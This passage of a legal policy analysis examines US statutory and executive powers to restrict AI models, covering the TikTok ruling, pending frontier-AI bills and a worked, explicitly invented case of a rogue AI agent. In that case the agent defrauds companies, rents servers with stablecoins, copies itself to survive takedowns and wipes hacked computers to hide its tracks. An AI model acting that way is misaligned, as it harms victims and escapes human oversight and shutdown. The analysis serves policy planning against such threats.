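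The government's other reason was its fear that China could secretly change what Americans saw on the app. This was harder to defend because it sounds more like a concern about content. The Court avoided the issue by finding that Congress would have passed the law for data protection alone, based on a House committee report and the large bipartisan votes.

Justice Sotomayor would have held that the First Amendment clearly applied. Justice Gorsuch had "serious reservations" about calling the law neutral but thought it was justified, partly because officials had spent years trying other solutions. He also complained that the justices had only two weeks to decide.

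This reasoning would make a hurried AI law harder to defend in court. The Court deferred to Congress after years of investigation and failed negotiation, and it used the committee report as evidence of what Congress wanted. Congress wrote the 2001 force authorization without any committee report. If Congress restricted AI models that quickly, the government would have much less evidence to show a judge who asked why milder measures wouldn't work.

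### The President's refusal to enforce the law

American users lost access to TikTok for 14 hours that January, according to ABC News' *TikTok finalizes deal to keep operating in US* (2026), and regained it after Trump promised to delay the law. On January 20, his first day back in office, he told the Attorney General not to enforce it for 75 days. The White House's *Application of Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act to TikTok* (2025) also forbade the Justice Department from ever penalizing companies for what they did during that period.

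Congress had allowed one extension of up to 90 days, and only if the President certified progress toward a sale. Trump delayed enforcement again in April, June and September, according to his later White House order, *Saving TikTok While Protecting National Security*. A new joint venture took over the American app on January 22, 2026, more than a year after the deadline. Axios' *TikTok divestiture deal closes* (2026) reports that the software company Oracle and two investment firms, Silver Lake and MGX, together own 45 percent of the venture.

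If Trump's promise turned out to be worthless, app stores and hosting companies that had trusted it could be fined up to $5,000 per user, or $850 billion for 170 million users. Attorney General Pam Bondi therefore sent them letters saying that they weren't violating the statute, which she said was "properly read" not to interfere with the President's core powers over national security and foreign affairs. Law professor Vladeck's *165. TikTok and the Dispensing Power* describes 21 of these letters, which became public in July 2025.

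Trump's complaint about timing was reasonable, since the TikTok ban took effect the day before his inauguration. Every administration also chooses which violations to pursue, but Bondi went much further than declining to prosecute. Rozenshtein (2025), in *The Government's Astonishing Constitutional Claims on TikTok*, points out that the statute is unambiguous and that the Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate foreign commerce. He thinks her promises probably wouldn't bind a later administration. Executive Functions' *An Authority to License Illegal Conduct* likens the claimed power to a civil pardon for anyone the President allows to break a national security law.

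Anyone else would find it difficult to make the executive enforce the Act, because Congress gave enforcement only to the Attorney General. In March 2026, two investors in Google's and Facebook's parent companies sued over the delays and the sale. Their main objection, according to CBS News' *Tech investors sue Trump administration, accusing it of violating TikTok ban* (2026), is that ByteDance still owns the recommendation algorithm and licenses it to the new company, although the law bars cooperation on the algorithm. ByteDance also kept 19.9 percent of the business, just under the legal limit of 20 percent. The government asked the court to dismiss the case, and the investors were still opposing that request in June, according to MLex's *Investors defend US case over TikTok divestiture deal* (2026).

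The statute survived in court, where the 2020 orders had failed, but it had little effect for a year because the President didn't want it enforced. For AI, this makes a statute most useful to a President who already wants to restrict a model and needs firm legal authority, and much less useful for making a reluctant President act. Congress could reduce this dependence on the President by letting state attorneys general or injured people sue AI companies directly, but letting many different plaintiffs seek emergency shutdowns would be risky.

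### What a new statute could add

Congress can regulate interstate commerce, so a new statute could cover a purely domestic incident, like the break-in at Hugging Face, without requiring a foreign interest or an export. It could also cover a developer's private use of a model before release.

Agencies can't create new crimes or fines for AI companies on their own, and they can't spend money that Congress hasn't provided. A statute could set penalties large enough to matter to a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, and fund government experts who could test a jailbreak on the day somebody reported it. It could also specify what evidence officials need, which court hears a challenge and how soon it must rule. For export controls, setting these rules for court challenges would mean changing the exemption that now keeps companies from bringing ordinary suits under the Administrative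 Procedure Act.

Any AI law must comply with the First Amendment, and the TikTok ruling offers it only limited protection from a challenge on those grounds. The justices stressed the "inherent narrowness" of their decision, which concerned an app under a foreign adversary's control. Anthropic and OpenAI also have First Amendment rights in the United States, which ByteDance lacks for what it does abroad.

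The purpose of the restriction would matter too. Officials worried that Fable's answers might help hackers. A ban for that reason depends on what the answers contain, so a court could call it content-based and apply strict scrutiny. The government might still win, as it did in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), when the Supreme Court upheld a ban on helping terrorist groups even when the help was advice on settling disputes peacefully. But a law that regulated what AI systems do, such as breaking into computers, or required companies to be able to shut them down would be much easier to defend than a list of forbidden answers.

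### Congress's record on frontier AI

Several bills in Congress would use these broader powers, but none has become law. Roll Call reported in July 2026 that lawmakers hadn't agreed on a federal framework for AI, which left AI regulation to state laws and general statutes.

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* is the more moderate of the two main proposals. Senators Josh Hawley (R-Missouri) and Richard Blumenthal (D-Connecticut) introduced it on September 29, 2025. It covers systems trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The Energy Department would have 90 days to set up a testing program, including classified tests and attempts to jailbreak each system. Developers would have to take part and hand over code, training data and weights on request. Anyone who released a covered system without complying would owe at least $1 million a day.

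The bill counts publishing open weights as a release, so it would apply to developers who make their models free to download. It would also have applied to OpenAI's prototype before the Hugging Face break-in, because developers must take part whether or not they plan to release a system. But the bill doesn't require a system to pass the tests, so a developer that took part and supplied the information could release a model with terrible results, and the Secretary would have no express power to stop it.

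The results would mainly help Congress write a later law. Within 360 days, the Secretary would have to recommend a permanent oversight system, which could include licensing. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. The bill provides no money, which could make the 90-day deadline hard to meet.

Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, became a cosponsor in March 2026. According to Chemical Facility Security News' *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938* (2026), her position on the Commerce Committee might help the bill get a hearing, though the AI industry's opposition could still stop it. Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* lists no action since the bill was referred to that committee on the day it was introduced. This bill will also expire in January.

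On September 23, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas proposed the far stricter Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause the development of advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Developers would then have to submit plans before building an advanced system and get approval before releasing it, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Individuals who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

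The definition of superintelligence would cause trouble in court. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, from Sanders and Casar, includes any system that can match or exceed human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or could easily be modified to do so. Today's best models arguably do that already. Hawley and Blumenthal define the term more narrowly, also requiring that the system can work by itself for long periods and could change its own functions in ways that might escape human control.

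The ban also covers "precursor" abilities, such as deceiving people or helping to design biological weapons. Casar said the bill wouldn't pause all AI systems. But a criminal law needs a clearer line than this, because judges can strike it down if people can't tell what it forbids.

Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, gave the bill little chance in a Republican Congress that had struggled to agree on much milder rules. The incoming Democratic majorities might not pass it either, because some supporters of AI safety laws don't want a ban. The head of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors but asked for "a more measured approach". President Trump, who said the day before the sponsors unveiled the bill that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", would probably veto it.

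Sanders had already tried to force Congress to act. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which he introduced in March, would stop the construction of new data centers until Congress passed a law protecting the public from AI. This would give AI companies a reason to want that law, but it would not affect models already running in existing data centers. The bill also went to the Commerce Committee.

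### Approving an order afterwards

The President could also restrict a model first, under the best available statute, and Congress could approve the order once it had time to vote.

On March 6, 1933, President Roosevelt closed the country's banks under a doubtful reading of the Trading with the Enemy Act. Three days later, Congress passed the Emergency Banking Act, which expressly approved what he had done. When Congress approves an action afterward, which is called ratification, courts generally treat the action as if Congress had authorized it from the start, provided that Congress had the power to authorize it and makes its approval clear.

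Courts have sometimes accepted much less. In *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld the steps two presidents took to carry out the agreement that freed the American hostages in Iran. President Carter had frozen Iran's assets under IEEPA in 1979. The engineering firm Dames & Moore sued Iran's atomic energy agency for about $3.4 million in unpaid bills and got a court order holding Iranian property to cover its claim. Under the agreement, the United States released Iran's assets and sent American companies' claims to an international tribunal. Carter canceled the court orders against Iranian property, and President Reagan suspended the lawsuits.

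Justice Rehnquist, writing for the Court, found that IEEPA authorized the first step. He acknowledged that no statute specifically authorized the second, but upheld it because Presidents had settled claims against foreign countries since 1799, Congress had passed laws to help carry out such settlements, and Congress hadn't objected to this one. He also stressed that the decision was narrow. Congress's response was closer to acquiescence than to ratification, since it never voted to approve the agreement.

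Government lawyers might cite *Dames & Moore* if the President restricted an AI model and Congress did nothing. Their case would be weak because a single 18-day order is not a long practice, and the lack of a long practice counted against the tariffs. Congress also hasn't clearly accepted the June order, since four House members asked for its legal basis.

An express vote by Congress would be much stronger. It could settle whether using a hosted model counts as an export, and it could add the expiry date and standards that the June order lacked. It couldn't cure a First Amendment violation or make it a crime to have used the model before the vote. The model would also already be offline when legislators voted, so it would be hard to tell whether the order had prevented an attack or there was never going to be one.

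The President would take a risk by asking Congress to authorize an AI order, because if Congress voted it down, a company challenging the order would cite that vote in court. In the steel seizure case, Justice Black counted Congress's earlier refusal to grant a similar power against Truman.

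## A worked case: an AI copying itself across rented servers

In this invented incident, an unknown person builds an AI agent on an American developer's open-weight model and releases it to make money. The agent sends companies false invoices, converts the proceeds into stablecoins (cryptocurrencies designed to hold a fixed value, usually a dollar), and rents servers with them from three American cloud companies and several hosts abroad. Each server runs a full copy of the agent. When one copy loses its server, another rents a replacement. The agent also wipes computers it has broken into, to hide its tracks.

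At hour 0, the FBI realizes that the break-ins are connected and have caused $200 million in damage. Investigators don't know who started the agent or whether that person still controls it, and they have found no foreign owner.

Parts of this scenario have already happened. *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes a malicious agent that was recruiting other agents to mine cryptocurrency. Sourbut (2026) writes in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* that AI systems have broken into other people's computers and out of their own test environments, but that a full escape is still hypothetical.

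### Warrants for the servers

The fastest step is for the FBI to call the three American cloud companies, which can close the accounts within hours. This needs no legal order because cloud companies generally forbid hacking in their terms of service. But the FBI will want the copies as evidence, and a company may hesitate to hand over a customer's data without a warrant.

Under Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure, a federal magistrate judge can authorize the seizure of property used in a crime, even if no emergency has been declared. The Congressional Research Service's *Disrupting Botnets* (2024) explains that investigators must show probable cause, meaning a fair probability, which can be less than 50 percent. They must also describe exactly what they want to search and seize.

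A warrant normally covers only property in the judge's own district. This complicated investigations of botnets, which are networks of hacked devices that someone controls remotely. The Justice Department complained that a large case might require 94 warrants in 94 districts at once. According to Coppage's *The New Rule 41*, Rule 41(b)(6) has since December 2016 let one judge approve remote searches outside the district if someone has used technology to conceal where the computers are, or has damaged computers without authorization in five or more districts.

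The provision on damaged computers applies more clearly to the victims' computers than to the servers the agent rents. In December 2023, the FBI used it to seek permission to delete Chinese hackers' malware from hundreds of American routers. The FBI's *Affidavit in Support of an Application Under Rule 41(b)(6)(B)* argued that the hackers had "damaged" the routers by installing software without authorization. That argument is weaker for a rented server, because the cloud company has agreed to let the customer install software, even if the customer lied about its identity. The FBI could therefore clean up the victims' computers with one warrant, but it would probably need ordinary warrants for the rented servers unless the agent had hidden their location. Getting those warrants is manageable because only three American cloud companies are involved.

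A challenger could also argue that nobody committed the main hacking offense, which applies to "whoever" knowingly transmits harmful code and intentionally causes damage. An AI agent isn't a person, and its creator may never have meant it to hack anyone. This argument probably wouldn't defeat a warrant, because somebody launched the agent and the judge needs only a fair probability of an offense. It would help the creator much more at a trial.

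### How long takedowns take

Getting a warrant can be quick, but the preparation takes longer. In the router case, the agent swore to the facts by telephone. American and allied agencies had publicly warned about the hackers 196 days before the judge signed the agent's affidavit, and the FBI tested its delete command on every router model it planned to clean.

A more recent operation was closer to what the FBI would want in this case. On March 19, 2026, investigators used seizure warrants against internet domains, virtual servers and other equipment behind four botnets, according to the Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026). The botnets had infected more than three million devices, including hundreds of thousands in the United States, and their operators sold access to criminals who flooded targets with traffic.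 Canadian and German police acted against the operators at the same time. Amazon Web Services, Google and Oracle were among the companies that helped.

The timing is less encouraging. One of the four, Aisuru, appeared in late 2024 and was launching record-breaking attacks by mid-2025, according to Krebs on Security (2026), so it operated for more than a year before the takedown. Sality, a botnet whose infected computers pass commands directly to one another, had been active since 2003 when American and European investigators disrupted it around September 1, 2026, according to the Justice Department's *Sality Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown*.

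The agent could be harder to stop than either. Police usually defeat a botnet by cutting the infected devices off from whoever controls them. They seize the control servers or, as with the decentralized Kelihos botnet, feed the devices false routing information so that the devices communicate only with an FBI server. But each copy of the agent can plan and act without instructions, so the FBI would have to find every copy.

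Prosecutors can also ask for a civil injunction under 18 U.S.C. § 1345, which lets a court stop certain frauds while the case is pending and requires it to proceed as soon as practicable. In 2014, the Justice Department used this section and a statute on illegal interception to make domain registries block the addresses used to control the Gameover Zeus botnet. The agent's false invoices are probably fraud, so the section could support similar orders here. However, it requires a "person" who is committing the fraud, and it doesn't cover hacking as such. A bill in the 2021–2022 Congress would have extended it to hacking that damages at least 100 computers in a year.

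### The four restrictions

Officials could cut off hosted versions of the model, but this would do little to stop the agent, which runs its own copies. They might still want to do it to deter imitators. An export-control letter to the companies hosting the model could take effect the same day, though only against foreign users. The companies would argue that the model is already published, but that may not be enough to overturn the order in court.

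Stopping the rental of computing power would help much more. Warrants could reach the known American servers on day 1, but a broader order, such as a ban on renting to anyone who pays in stablecoins, would have no good legal basis. IEEPA requires a foreign interest in the property, and the Defense Production Act would require officials to show a shortage of computing power.

Payments are a promising target because the company that issues a stablecoin can often freeze the coins in a particular wallet. OFAC's existing cyber sanctions cover only foreign persons, so it can't use them here. Prosecutors could instead get a warrant for the coins or file a civil forfeiture case, which is a lawsuit against property that came from a crime or helped someone commit it. A challenge is more likely to come from an innocent business that the agent paid or robbed than from the agent's creator, who would have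 to come forward to claim the money. Prosecutors would need to act quickly, because the agent could exchange its stablecoins for a cryptocurrency that no company can freeze.

The weights are already public. The developer and the download sites could remove the files within hours if officials asked, but that wouldn't affect the agent's own copies.

The times in the table are estimates that assume the FBI has already identified the servers and wallets.

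| Restriction | Best existing basis | Earliest effect | Who would sue | Strongest claim against it | What only Congress could add |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut off hosted versions of the model | Export-control letter covering foreign users | Day 1 | A hosting company or its customers | Export rules exclude published software | Power to cut off American users too |
| Stop renting computing power to the agent | Warrants for identified American servers | Day 1 | A cloud company, or a customer whose data the FBI also took | The warrant covers more than the agent's property | Power to suspend a whole class of unverified customers, American or foreign |
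| Freeze payments | Seizure warrants, then civil forfeiture | Days 1–3 | Anyone who claims the coins | The coins belong to an innocent owner | A fast temporary freeze for hacking cases with no known foreign owner |
| Stop release of the weights | None; officials can ask for voluntary removal | Hours, if the sites agree | The developer or a download site, if officials compelled removal | The First Amendment protects publication | Rules for future releases, since no law can recall the copies |

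### Emergency directives and section 706

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, can issue emergency directives, but they bind only federal civilian agencies. Congress created this power to protect the government's own information systems. According to CISA's *ED 24-02*, it covers systems that other organizations run for an agency, but not national security systems or those of the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies.

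A directive can still reach some cloud companies indirectly. On February 25, 2026, CISA issued one about flaws in Cisco networking equipment. That evening, FedRAMP, the program that approves cloud services for federal use, emailed every provider in its marketplace, according to FedRAMP's *Emergency Directive 26-03 Mitigate Vulnerabilities in Cisco-SD WAN Systems* (2026). The directive didn't bind anyone else, so WaterISAC's *CISA Sends Emergency Directive to Mitigate Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026) could only urge water utilities to follow it. In the invented case, CISA could make agencies block the agent's known addresses on day 1, but it couldn't make a cloud company remove the agent from a commercial server.

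Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 looks much more powerful. JURIST's *No Congressional Approval Needed* (2025) says it gives the President sweeping authority over communications in wartime or a national emergency. But the text, in the U.S. Code's *Title 47 § 606*, sets different conditions for different equipment. In a national emergency, the President can close radio stations and devices that emit radio waves and could aid navigation beyond five miles. To close or take over wire communication facilities, which might include internet cables and data centers, he must proclaim a "state or threat of war involving the United States".

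An agent with no known owner would hardly justify that proclamation. The President's lawyers could try the radio power instead. The Institute for Law & AI thinks the definition of a device in that provision could arguably cover most data centers, but that courts might well disagree. The provision's history supports a narrower reading, because Congress revised it in 1951 to deal with radio equipment that could help an enemy navigate.

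Even in a war, the power would be a crude way to stop one customer, since closing a data center would disconnect everyone else who used it. The penalty for willfully refusing an order is also tiny for a large company. A corporation can be fined at most $5,000, although an individual could go to prison for a year.

### From day 14 to day 90

The FBI generally has 14 days to carry out a warrant. By the end of that period, it would probably have seized the American servers it knew about and be seeking new warrants as the AI rented replacements. It would also have to notify the people whose computers it had searched, usually within 30 days of the search, though in the router case it asked for up to 60.

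The copies abroad would keep running until foreign hosts or police acted. If most of the attacks now came from those servers, the President could argue under IEEPA that the threat had its source "in substantial part" outside the United States. Payments to the foreign hosts would also involve a foreign interest. In the third week, he might therefore forbid Americans from paying any host that refused to remove the agent.

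This argument is better than the one about foreign-made chips because the attacks would come from abroad. A judge might still doubt that an American agent becomes a foreign threat by renting a foreign server. The hosts' ordinary customers would also have good reason to complain.

Congress could have a new law in place by day 45 if it moved as fast as it did on the Patriot Act. The most useful provision would probably require cloud companies to verify all their customers, though many companies might not finish by day 90.

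Suppose that by day 90 the FBI has removed every American copy it can find, and the attacks have stopped. Officials still can't prove that no copy survives abroad, and one would be enough to restart the attacks. They would have an honest reason to keep the emergency measures in force, and no obvious date to end them.

### Changing one fact

If a foreign state owned the servers, IEEPA would become the best route for blocking payments. The President could cut the state's hosting company off from the American financial system, perhaps on day 1. Owning the servers wouldn't prove that the state ran the agent, because the agent might have rented them like any other customer, but the statute lets officials block property while they investigate.

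Warrants would still be the best way to deal with computers in the United States. In April 2026, the Justice Department announced that the FBI had sent court-approved commands to routers that Russian military intelligence had hijacked in more than 23 states. The operation covered only the American part of the network. If a hostile state were involved, the President could also use section 706, provided the President could credibly proclaim a threat of war.

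The case would be much easier if one American company hosted the model and the agent had to reach it over the internet. The company could close the agent's accounts within hours, or withdraw the model if the agent kept opening new ones. If the company refused, an export-control letter like the one Anthropic received in June would be the fastest way to compel it, though the letter would directly cover only foreign users.

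The AI Kill Switch Act would fit this version better than the original because officials could order the company to suspend the agent's accounts, provided the company was large enough for the bill to cover. But the U.S. House bill would give the company 15 days to report the incident, which is far too long if the agent is still spreading.

Finally, suppose somebody built the agent from stolen weights that the developer planned to release but hadn't yet published. Commerce could send the developer an export-control letter on day 1 to stop the release. The developer's strongest claim would be that the letter was a prior restraint on speech, but the government could point to $200 million in actual damage, which is better evidence than it has made public about Fable. Many developers would also postpone the release voluntarily.

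The theft would also make it easier for the FBI to seize copies in the United States. Rule 41 lets judges authorize the seizure of illegally possessed items, so investigators would not have to show that a stolen copy had attacked anyone. The thief could still publish the weights from abroad, so officials would have to find the thief before the developer's delay could do much good.
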